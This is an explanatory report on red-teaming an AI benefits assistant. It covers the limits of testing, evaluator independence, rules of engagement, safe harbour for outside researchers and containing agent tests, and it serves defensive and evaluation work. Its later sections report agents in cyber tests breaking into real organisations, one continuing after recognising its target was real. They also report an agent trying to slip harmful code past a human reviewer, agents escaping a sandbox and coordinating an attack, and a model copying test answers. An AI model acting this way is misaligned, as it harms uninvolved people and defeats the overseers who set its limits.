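However, two testers using a list can get comparable results, and a regulator can check them. A list also keeps old attacks in the test. One manager told his red team to use their imaginations because he assumed engineers would already have fixed anything documented online, but a team that looks only for new attacks will never test that assumption.

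A list of banned words is clearly not enough for the council, because the assistant could politely tell a claimant the wrong deadline without using any of them. Automated tools can check for these words with little effort, which leaves the human testers' time for everything else.

The same conflict lies behind the charge of "security theater", a term for measures that reassure people more than they protect them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* bases the charge on its six cases and a survey of 104 research papers. It objects partly to the lack of an agreed reporting standard. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Only three of the six cases came with public examples of the testers' findings. The paper warns that without clear repairs, red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process" that lets a company say it tested its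 product without saying what it found or fixed.

The research papers had a related bias toward harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with such harms, 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone would call a failure, such as leaks of private information, 14 covered both, and two covered neither. A finding is much easier to dispute or suppress when nobody agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure.

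Part of the best reply to the charge comes from the same paper. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The paper also concedes that companies may do useful work that its reviewers couldn't see.

Even a tightly bounded test can find faults. Friedler and colleagues describe a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute slots. The organisers had set 21 challenges in advance, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to claim to be a licensed therapist. Some participants thought this wasn't red-teaming at all, because it ruled out finding unexpected faults. Yet of the more than 2,000 submissions to the credit card challenge, more than 1,000 showed a model revealing the number. Judges accepted about half of the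 submissions across all the challenges, though participants chose which attempts to submit.

Those were real faults, and a company could fix them. Friedler and colleagues conclude that red-teaming works well when everyone can agree on what a flaw looks like, and badly when it serves as a seal of approval. That seems right, and largely settles the dispute. The critics have a strong case against what companies claim after a limited test, but a much weaker one against running the test. After checking a keyword list, the council may say that the assistant did not reproduce the listed words in testing, but not that it is safe for claimants.

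### The paying client's scope against harms to others

Every test needs limits, and the client who pays for it has a fair claim to set them. The client owns the system, has a finite budget and may be liable if a tester breaks something. But a client has less reason to pay for finding harms to other people.

A contractor told Ren and colleagues about testing an AI weather forecasting system. His team found a back door that let them pause the system's sensors, and they also fabricated reports of weather disasters. The leadership first thought these fakes, which had entertaining touches, might make good social media promotion, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. According to the contractor, the flaw was in the system's design and the defenders could not fix it. The people who would act on a false storm warning had no say in the dispute. Ren and colleagues did not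 report the leaders' side of it.

The council could also face a less visible conflict. Suppose its contractor discovers that the assistant obeys hidden instructions because of a fault in the developer's software. Thirty other councils use the same software but are not covered by the contract. The contractor wants the council's next contract, and the developer wants the fault kept secret until it has a repair. How the contractor should warn the other councils is a question of reporting, but it can warn them only if its contract allows it.

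An outside evaluator can help settle these conflicts only if it is free to displease its client. Money is the most obvious obstacle. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. It would have evaluators disclose financial conflicts of interest and step aside where necessary, but it considers political and ideological conflicts harder to spot and contain.

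Developers can influence evaluators through access as much as through money. They decide who may examine their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recounts, and many rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, in which the evaluator can only enter prompts and read the answers. A developer that dislikes a report can deny the same evaluator access to its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access. Auditors in other fields face similar pressure, but mandatory audits, standard contract terms and regulatory oversight partly protect them.

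*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that an evaluator working inside an AI company have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work. It also warns against giving the developer too much control over the evaluator's notes. An evaluator who needs permission to take her notes home will find it hard to report something the developer doesn't want known. The developer also has legitimate secrets, and vetting the evaluator's staff can help protect them, though it adds cost and delay.

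The client can also influence the result through its choice of testers, without asking anyone to lie. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to plan their attacks around that knowledge, and so try attacks the developers have already defended against. A client could therefore get a reassuring report by hiring people who think like its own engineers.

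Much of the argument about independence is based on incentives rather than measured effects. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for research into when, why and how evaluators can be swayed. The Chinese interviews do include first-hand reports of pressure on contractors. Scale is a milder example of the problem. It sells testing to leading laboratories and also publishes scores for the kind of model they make. Its scores may be accurate, but a buyer should want someone who doesn't sell to those laboratories to repeat the test.

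The council can pay the contractor the same fee whatever the findings, give the claimants' group the full results, and let its audit department choose the contractor, even though it can't reform the market for evaluators.

### Procedures for settling a dispute

Five procedures would help the council, and it should adopt them before anyone has a result to defend. None of the studies above compares exercises that used these procedures with exercises that didn't. The evidence for most of them is testimony and argument, though the retest is a partial exception.

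**Decisions need a named owner.** The head of the benefits service already decides whether the assistant opens. The developer needs to name somebody too, because the council can't repair the underlying model. The contractor on the weather project said he received "subtle directives from various leaders", an arrangement in which nobody has to answer for the decision. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions for future exercises, including who is in charge of each repair and what holds that person to account.

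**Minimum protections that no party can trade away.** *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* advises the people behind a project to state at the start what the system must never be allowed to do. The council might decide that the assistant must never show one person's record to another, and must never refuse a question without telling the claimant how to reach staff. Testing can't guarantee that the assistant will never break these rules, so in practice a confirmed breach stops the launch until somebody fixes it. The list should stay short, because the parties will have nothing left to negotiate with if every preference becomes an absolute rule. DEF CON offers some indirect support, since judges could check the result of its credit card challenge.

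If the council picks the normal setting over the claimants' objections, the record should give the cost ratio that each side used and the reasons for it. A later reviewer can then check whether wrong answers did as little harm as the council assumed. A manager may also hesitate to give an instruction to let the defenders win if it has to be written down. Nobody has measured whether recording dissent works. A junior tester may be afraid to sign an objection, so the red team should be able to object as a group.

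The red team and the claimants' group should be able to appeal to someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch date, such as the chair of the council's audit committee. The chair could have five working days to answer. An appeal would pause the launch only if it alleged a breach of the minimum protections, because otherwise any party could block the launch by appealing. The support for this is by analogy with other kinds of auditing, where outside oversight gives auditors some protection from the companies they examine.

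**A retest before launch** has the best evidence behind it, because repairs do cause new faults. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites research in which attempts to make models safer left them refusing harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke. A team that only repeated its old attacks would have called that repair a success. The council's testers should therefore repeat the attacks that worked, reword some of them in case the developer blocked only the exact phrasing, and ask new, ordinary questions to count the refusals.

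The council currently plans to use all 200 hours on the first round, which leaves no time for any of this. Holding back 40 hours would mean finding somewhat fewer faults, but the head of the benefits service would know whether the repairs had worked before she opened the assistant to claimants.

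## Getting permission and writing the rules of engagement

The testers need permission to attack the system before they use any of the council's 200 hours, and the council can give only part of that permission. The council runs the website, but the developer runs the model. Suppose another firm hosts the case records and a fourth organisation supplies the document reader, which turns uploaded payslips into text for the model. A single test message could then pass through all four organisations' computers.

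### Who can authorise what

Permission to attack a system has to come from whoever controls it. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, NIST's manual for conventional security tests, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) explain that if part of an organisation's network sits on another firm's equipment, that firm usually has to consent in writing too. They see a similar need when several organisations share one machine.

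Suppose a tester uploads 500 damaged payslips to see what the assistant does with them. The council agreed to the uploads, but the document reader also serves other councils, and the damaged files make it unusable for an afternoon. The council could not have consented to that, because it doesn't run the reader and much of the disruption falls on the other councils.

The exact division depends on the contracts, but it might look like this:

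| Part of the system | Who controls it | What the council can permit alone | What needs the other firm's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website, standing instructions, guidance pages | Council | Any attack on a test copy that the council hosts | Nothing |
| Language model | Developer | Questions that the developer's terms allow | Prompts that the terms forbid, and attacks on the developer's own computers |
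| Case-record system | Hosting firm | Normal use of test accounts | Attempts to break in or to reach other customers' data |
| Document reader | Document firm | Ordinary files in ordinary numbers | Damaged files, or very large numbers of files |

Likewise, the developer can authorize testers to try to talk its model out of a refusal, but it can't authorize them to read the council's case records.

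HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside hackers who look for flaws, states this limit in its standard promise for AI research. An organisation that adopts the promise says that it can't authorise research on third parties' AI systems and that the promise doesn't bind those third parties. A tester with the council's written permission could therefore still lose her account with the developer.

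The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) recommends sorting every component by where it came from. With a commercial model, testers can usually only enter prompts and read the answers. They also have to stay within any query limit and avoid attacks that would slow the service for other customers. If the organisation runs open-source software for its own use, testers can look inside it and even try to overload it. The council could get this freedom by testing an open model on its own computers, but it would learn little about the assistant unless the assistant used that model too.

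The Institute also advises red teams to follow outside suppliers' terms of use, ask them for logs, and notify organisations whose systems the attacks may affect. Notice is enough for a firm that might only see odd traffic, but a firm whose system the testers plan to attack should have the chance to refuse.

If the document firm refuses, the testers can replace its reader with a dummy that returns text they have prepared. They could still test whether the assistant obeys instructions hidden in that text, but not whether the real reader would have passed those instructions on, and the report should say so.

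The council should also give testers a separate account with the developer. If testers use the council's main account to ask for help with weapons, the developer's monitoring system may suspend that account, which would cut off every other council service that depends on it.

### Testers whom nobody invited

After the launch, a university researcher might want to check whether the assistant gives worse advice to disabled claimants. Nobody has invited her, so no rules of engagement protect her. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes what outsiders like her risk when they test AI systems already on the market.

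Her first problem would be the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms of popular systems generally prohibited getting around a model's safeguards, whatever the reason. Companies could close an account for this, often without explanation. The review found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

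Longpre and colleagues know of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures. The company gave no refunds, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts. Its terms warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

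This is good evidence that bans happen but not that they are common. It comes from the researchers' own experience and informal talks with colleagues, and they withhold most of the details to protect people's anonymity. They also note that their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation and doesn't show how many of the users were researchers. But at nearly 8,000 bans a day, a company can't easily ask each user what they were trying to learn.

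Legal action is a rarer but more frightening threat. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical lock on copyrighted work. Serious violations of either can be crimes. Longpre and colleagues admit that these laws are complicated to apply to attacks on AI models, though OpenAI has already accused the *New York Times* of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, which is one more reason for the council's own testers to get written permission.

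American security researchers have some protection from prosecution. In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to find or fix a security flaw and designed to avoid harm. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The researcher studying disabled claimants, for example, is testing for bad advice, which harms people but isn't obviously a security flaw. The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

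Uncertainty also affects which faults people study. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or share their results only with close contacts. If so, the public would learn least about the most serious faults.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want companies to create a safe harbour by making two voluntary promises. In the legal promise, a company agrees not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the copyright act, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

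Under the technical promise, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, would offer a transparent appeal, and would restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It also could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. If they found other people's data, they would stop, report it, and delete their copies. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. When the paper appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this.

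Longpre and colleagues mostly answer objections they raise themselves. The most serious is that criminals would claim to be researchers. They reply that a safe harbour protects people according to what they did. A criminal's conduct would not qualify when it was reviewed afterwards, so the law would deter him as much as before.

This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans. A court can decide a year later that someone acted in bad faith, but a ban has to take effect before that person gets instructions for making a weapon. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies need a way to tell researchers from criminals, and propose two. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, give them access through the organisation's own keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. Or companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer a fair appeal. It seems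 sensible to require vetting for the most dangerous subjects and rely on appeals for the rest, since researchers don't need a background check to ask about subjects like housing benefit.

Companies might also reply that they already run programmes for outside researchers. The paper objects that the companies choose who gets in, that people who know their employees seem to have an advantage, and that some applicants never hear back. Letting universities choose would help, but it could create a new favouritism. For example, a welfare adviser who knows which answers would cost a claimant money may have no university to vouch for her.

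Even a company's generous promise not to sue researchers doesn't protect them from criminal charges, so permission to test for child abuse material, for example, has to come from governments. The promise also doesn't stop another firm in the supply chain from suing.

### What outsiders can rely on in 2026

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). OpenAI had already widened its own safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues, who welcomed the change but found its scope somewhat ambiguous.

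The broadest offer since then comes from HackerOne (2026), which announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. It adds to HackerOne's existing promise for traditional security research by covering tests of a model's behaviour, such as getting past its safeguards. According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action and to support researchers whom third parties pursue over authorised work. HackerOne says a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

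HackerOne switches the security promise on by default for new programmes, but each company has to select the AI promise itself. Adopting the AI promise doesn't add any systems to the list that outsiders may test, so a company could display the badge and keep its most important product off the list. Anthropic's old disclosure programme on HackerOne had closed by May 2026 in favour of a new bounty programme. The old programme's listing showed the security promise as adopted and left the field for the AI promise blank.

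Some developers also pay outsiders to find particular kinds of flaws. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it includes risks from AI agents, such as a third party's text taking control of an agent or an agent leaking data. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, a method that gets its model to answer a whole set of harmful biology questions. But Anthropic must approve each participant, the offer covers only attacks on one set of filters, and Anthropic alone judges the results.

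The chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee has urged the Copyright Office to extend its exemption for good-faith security research to AI safety, but his request doesn't protect anyone by itself. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

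An outsider's protection therefore depends on the company, the programme and the type of flaw. Little of it clearly covers the researcher studying disabled claimants. The council could help by publishing a list of the questions and methods it welcomes, promising not to sue people who keep to them, and warning them that the developer has made no such promise.

### What the rules should contain

Invited testers can agree everything in advance. Scarfone and colleagues describe rules of engagement as a test plan that also authorises things the organisation normally forbids, such as breaking into its computers. The document protects the testers as well as the council, because if a manager later asks why someone was attacking the upload page at 8 p.m., the testers can show who agreed to it.

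The rules should begin by stating the decision the test will inform and the exact system being tested. For an AI product, *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center, adds details that a conventional plan would omit: what is in the system's memory when the test starts, the tester's language and user role, and the settings that control how much the system's answers vary. If a supplier won't disclose one of these, the rules should record it as unknown.

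Scarfone and colleagues recommend listing the systems that testers may attack and those they must leave alone, by network address and preferably by name too. For example, testers might have to leave alone a payroll database that is too important to risk. Addresses are less useful for cloud services, where one address may serve thousands of customers, so the council should also name the accounts, tools and records involved.

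The rules should also specify where the test takes place. Attacks on a live service can slow it down or set off its defences. If the system learns from user input, attacks may make it worse, so somebody has to plan how to restore it. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests using a test copy when live testing is too difficult, but warns that the results may differ.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend listing prohibited activities in wording that leaves "no room for interpretation". It also helps to settle how far testers may take a successful attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between pointing out that an attack might work, gathering evidence that it probably would, and carrying it out. For example, if testers hide an instruction in a payslip for the assistant to delete a record, the council has to decide whether they should stop when the assistant agrees or let it delete an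 invented record.

The data section covers what testers may collect, how they store and send it, and when they destroy it. It should also cover the test results. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises organisations to agree on confidentiality with outside testers and to forbid subcontracting. These terms would help keep the council's results from reaching a firm it doesn't know.

Testers should use named accounts and keep a log. Scarfone and colleagues say a handwritten log should record at least the time, the tester, the testing and target computers, the tool, the command and any comments. The council can use the log to distinguish its testers from a real intruder, and the log can also help show that a tester didn't cause a fault.

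Conventional rules often include little about spending, but automated attacks on a paid model can become expensive. Suppose an attack program runs 500 conversations an hour at 10p each, which comes to £50 an hour. If someone accidentally leaves it running from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the bill is £3,200. The rules should therefore set a spending cap that stops the program automatically, because a warning email could go unread all weekend.

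Some security tests involve tricking staff into giving away a password, so the rules should say whether testers may do this, and to whom. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest a letter of one or two pages that testers can show to anyone who challenges them. If a test is secret, the plan should explain how staff who notice it can raise the alarm internally without alerting outside emergency teams.

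Stop conditions are events, named in advance, that halt or pause the test. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of testers who discover traces of a real intruder, which raises the questions of whether they should stop and who may let them start again. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that the parties agree on the criteria for stopping, the damage they expect and how they would repair it. The essay adds the question of whether testers who confirm a severe fault may keep exploring it or must save the evidence and wait.

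Any tester should be able to stop the test, since testers will often see a problem first. Restarting should require approval from a named manager, or from a deputy if the manager is away. Scarfone and colleagues want at least the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management to sign the rules of engagement, and they recommend involving lawyers in any test that tries to break in. If the system is shared, its other owners should sign too.

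All this advice rests on professional experience, not on experiments comparing tests with and without written rules. NIST's manual also dates from 2008, long before chatbots like the council's existed. But its questions about permission are still the right ones, and spending an afternoon answering them is much easier than arguing later about who authorised a test that caused an accident.

### What AI agents add

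When a security test involves an AI agent, the rules have to cover what the agent might decide to do as well as what the testers plan to do. People running a conventional test choose their next step and can ask when they are unsure, but an agent chooses many steps quickly by itself and may treat a gap in its instructions as permission. This applies whether the agent is the attacker or the system under attack, as the council's assistant would be if it could change records.

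The agent's permissions matter more than its network address. Suppose the assistant can send emails, and a hidden instruction makes it send a claimant's details to a stranger. This doesn't require breaking into the email system, because the council gave the assistant the tool and its account is allowed to use it. The rules should therefore list each tool, what the agent may do with it, and whether it has real-world effects during the test. They should also state in one sentence whether internet access is allowed, since the rules of some agent tests have left this unclear.

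Agents can also carry the effects of one test into the next. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, an instruction that a tester planted on Monday may change its answers on Tuesday. The testers then can't tell which attack worked. The rules should specify when to clear the assistant's memory and restore its files.

The same attack may also work on one attempt and fail on the next. If an attack works one time in five, ten attempts will all fail about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Security testers may be used to faults that appear every time they repeat the same steps, so the rules for testing an agent should set how many times to repeat an important attack, and the spending cap should leave room for those repeats.

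Since organisers often tell AI attackers to ignore legal and ethical limits, a written prohibition is a weak safeguard on its own. If an agent must not contact the live website, the software around it should block the connection.

### Whether rules make testing timid

Testers may object that a real attacker doesn't ask for permission or stop at an exclusion list. If the rules hold testers to these limits, the council will learn only how the assistant copes with attackers who observe them. Scarfone and colleagues recognise a similar problem, that fear of disrupting a system can lead testers to gather too little information about it.

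The best rules limit the effects of testing and leave testers' ideas alone. Under the rule "No message may reach a real claimant", testers can still impersonate the head of the benefits service, write in Welsh, hide instructions in a payslip or spend three hours wearing the assistant down. A rule such as "Do not pretend to be a council employee when you talk to the assistant" limits ideas, and would keep testers from finding a fault that fraudsters could easily use. The essay takes a similar view, that rules should fix the target, the authority and the safety limits while leaving testers free to explore within them.

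Limits on effects can still hide faults. If testers never touch the live record system, they won't notice if somebody gave the live assistant access to the wrong folder. The council can reduce this risk by copying the live access settings to the test system and checking that they match before launch, but some difference may remain. Accepting the remaining risk is reasonable because it avoids exposing real claimants, as long as the risk is stated in the report.

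### Draft rules for the benefits assistant

The council's rules could fit on two pages, with technical details in annexes. The names are invented:

> This test will help Helen Marsh, head of the benefits service, decide whether to open the assistant, open it without uploads, or wait. Testers will attack the test copy described in Annex A, which lists the versions of the model, instructions, guidance pages, tools and filters. If anyone changes these, testing pauses until Annex A is correct. Testers may attack only the assistant, its upload page and the test copies of the record system and document reader. The test copy has no internet access except its connection to the developer's model. The record system will contain 40 claimants invented by the council, and no tester may open, copy or ask for a live case record. Testers may use any wording, language, false identity or file content, but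 they may not try to overload a service, and attack software may run only while a tester is watching it. They will use only the accounts in Annex B, which will stop working when the model bill reaches £1,500. The assistant's emails will go only to test inboxes, and testers may not try to trick staff or claimants. Any tester may stop the test. All testing stops if a real person's data appears, if a test message, file or command reaches a system outside these permitted targets, or if a live council service slows down or fails during testing. The tester then phones Alan Whitcombe, data protection officer, in the first case; Farida Begum, head of IT security, in the second; or Ian Prosser, IT operations manager, in the third. Only the person named for that case may restart the test, in writing. Annex C gives their phone numbers and deputies. The developer, the hosting firm, the document firm,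 Helen Marsh and the red team's leader will sign these rules.

Testers can use the synthetic claimants to look for leaks without exposing anybody. The council can give one of them a former partner with a made-up address, then ask testers to get that address while logged in as somebody else. If they succeed, they have found a serious fault but have no reason to stop. They stop only if they get a real person's address, because that would mean the test copy contains live data.

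The council should check each clause by asking whether two strangers would agree on what breaks it. A first draft of the overload rule might have read:

> Testers should take reasonable care not to disrupt connected systems.

One tester might think that 50 files an hour was reasonable, while another might send 5,000. Neither would know whether a slow response counted as disruption, or whom to tell. A usable version, which could go in an annex to clause 5, would read:

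> Testers may send the document reader up to 30 files an hour, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. If it returns three errors in a row, they must stop sending files and phone Ian Prosser.

Before it signs, the document firm can decide whether its reader can handle 30 files an hour, and the council can program its upload page to reject any files over that limit.

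## Keeping tests of AI agents away from outside systems

The council's rules state that its test copy has no internet access except its connection to the developer's model. Somebody has to check this, because in 2026 AI agents in hacking tests broke into real organisations' computers, and some of the testers had believed the agents were offline.

Those agents were far more dangerous than a benefits assistant because their task was to break into computers. But most of the missing safeguards are ordinary, and the council's test needs them too.

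### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers of models sold to the public usually train them to refuse harmful requests, add classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), and watch for signs of misuse. In reduced-safeguard testing, testers turn off some of these protections to measure what the model can do without them.

Suppose a model solves 5 of 100 hacking challenges with its filters on. The developer can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the filters got in the way. If the model solves 60 with the filters off, the developer learns that a criminal who got past the filters would have a capable hacking tool, so the filters need to be very good. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) similarly says that the company needs to know what the underlying model can do before it can design suitable safeguards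 for release.

Tests vary in how much protection they remove. Some use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the usual safety training. The Anthropic models in the 2026 breaches still had that training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

An agent in such a test has instructions to attack something and no filter to stop it, so safety depends mostly on containment, the technical barriers that keep a test from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic writes that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that the protections on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the breaches.

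Anthropic now says that an advanced agent is a substantial threat even when the test contains nothing worth stealing. It says testers have to stop treating a simulated network as a low-risk place for a dangerous test just because everything inside it is invented.

### An offline test with an open connection

Irregular builds and runs hacking tests for leading AI developers. The Anthropic models were attempting its capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were online, and neither company noticed.

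The earliest breach dates from April 2026. Anthropic discovered it in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organisations.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and the same company. Irregular had invented a target for the exercise, but the target's name matched a real website. The model reached the real company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

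In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code on the public internet for about an hour, and the code ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to reach more of that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign that somebody had staged them.

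The last run involved an unreleased research model. When it couldn't reach its fictional target, it scanned roughly 9,000 others and got into one company's application. It later determined that the company was not part of the exercise and stopped.

The newest model stopped, though only after breaking into a real company, and the oldest did not stop. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. It is right to be cautious, because the three models faced different scenarios with different clues, and the four Opus runs are closer to one case than to four.

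Anthropic also considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model act as people intend. This fairly describes how each run began, because a model that believes it is offline has some reason to treat everything it finds as simulated. The description is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming the set-up, though it does say that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed about its surroundings.

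Anthropic says the tests lacked several safeguards. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the logs during the tests, and the prompt didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. Both companies could also have read the records more thoroughly afterwards.

Other developers' models ran in the same faulty environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into the real website that shared the invented name, then found and used credentials to operate it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also compromised an outside organisation during Irregular's tests.

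### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the invented name. The company says it normally checks such names against real businesses and websites, but that this domain was little known and the first check missed it. The instructions gave the models the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and most runs stayed within that network. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

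Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario and says the later disclosures are not materially separate incidents. Anthropic describes three different scenarios. Both accounts could be right if Irregular means that one fault, the open connection, explains all the incidents. But Anthropic reports a name clash in only one of its three incidents, so a better name would not have prevented the other two.

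The open connection has drawn the most criticism. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during testing is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular says it has fixed the faults, but CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company provides few details about how.

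Irregular also argues that these incidents were hard to spot because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, and ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly all of that activity. This is a real difficulty inside the simulated network, but a weaker excuse at the edge of a network that should be offline. Any successful connection to the outside is a fault there, whatever the agent is doing with it, so an alarm on that connection would not have had to distinguish a legitimate attack from an illegitimate one.

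### A test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different failure in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a skilled human attacker.

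In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who reviewed changes to it, but the reviewer refused the code. The case also raises the question of what testers owe to people who never agreed to take part. AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm from these actions, but the institute admits that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a reliable technical barrier, prevented it.

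GPT-5.6 Sol used outside accounts and services and exposed a server with harmful content to the public internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

Nobody had told these agents that they were offline. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not tell them how they could and could not use the internet. AISI had also made mistakes in some prompts, which led agents to think they could not solve the challenge within its limits. These mistakes can't fully explain why agents went out of bounds, because in some runs they did so even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

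The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had no monitoring for the test itself. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI writes that it surfaced the behaviour "in a controlled evaluation", but this overstates how controlled the test was, since the agents had been approaching strangers for up to three days.

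| | Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What testers told the agents | That they were offline | Which networks to attack, but not how they could use the internet |
| Developer's classifiers | Off | Off |
| Reported total | 6 of 141,006 runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Outsiders reached | Three organisations, and other systems that ran the harmful code | A public software project, its maintainers and other online services |
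| How it came to light | A review of old records, up to three months later | A general security alert, up to three days later |
| Main safeguards missing | A check of the connection, and live monitoring | Limits on internet use, and live monitoring |

In a third kind of failure, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test environment that really was isolated and reach the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

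The Greek technology outlet Infocom reports another case, in which Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the limits of its test environment and copied the test answers from a public website. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing. The outsiders affected include an Australian government health portal and three companies that Google's Gemini breached in May. The co-founder believes the true number is over 80 but does not show the count behind that figure.

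### Why the two rates can't be compared

Anthropic's six runs come to about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's ten come to about 1 in 12. Comparing these rates to judge which test was more dangerous is meaningless, even though AISI's is nearly 2,000 times as high.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action directed at the outside world, including failed attempts. Much of what AISI recorded might not have counted under Anthropic's standard.

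The denominators also differ. Anthropic searched a large collection of past runs, presumably including many short or easy ones that gave a model little reason to look outside the test environment. AISI's 122 runs all posed the same hard challenge and allowed internet access. The number of runs for each of Anthropic's three faulty scenarios would be a better denominator, but Anthropic has not published it.

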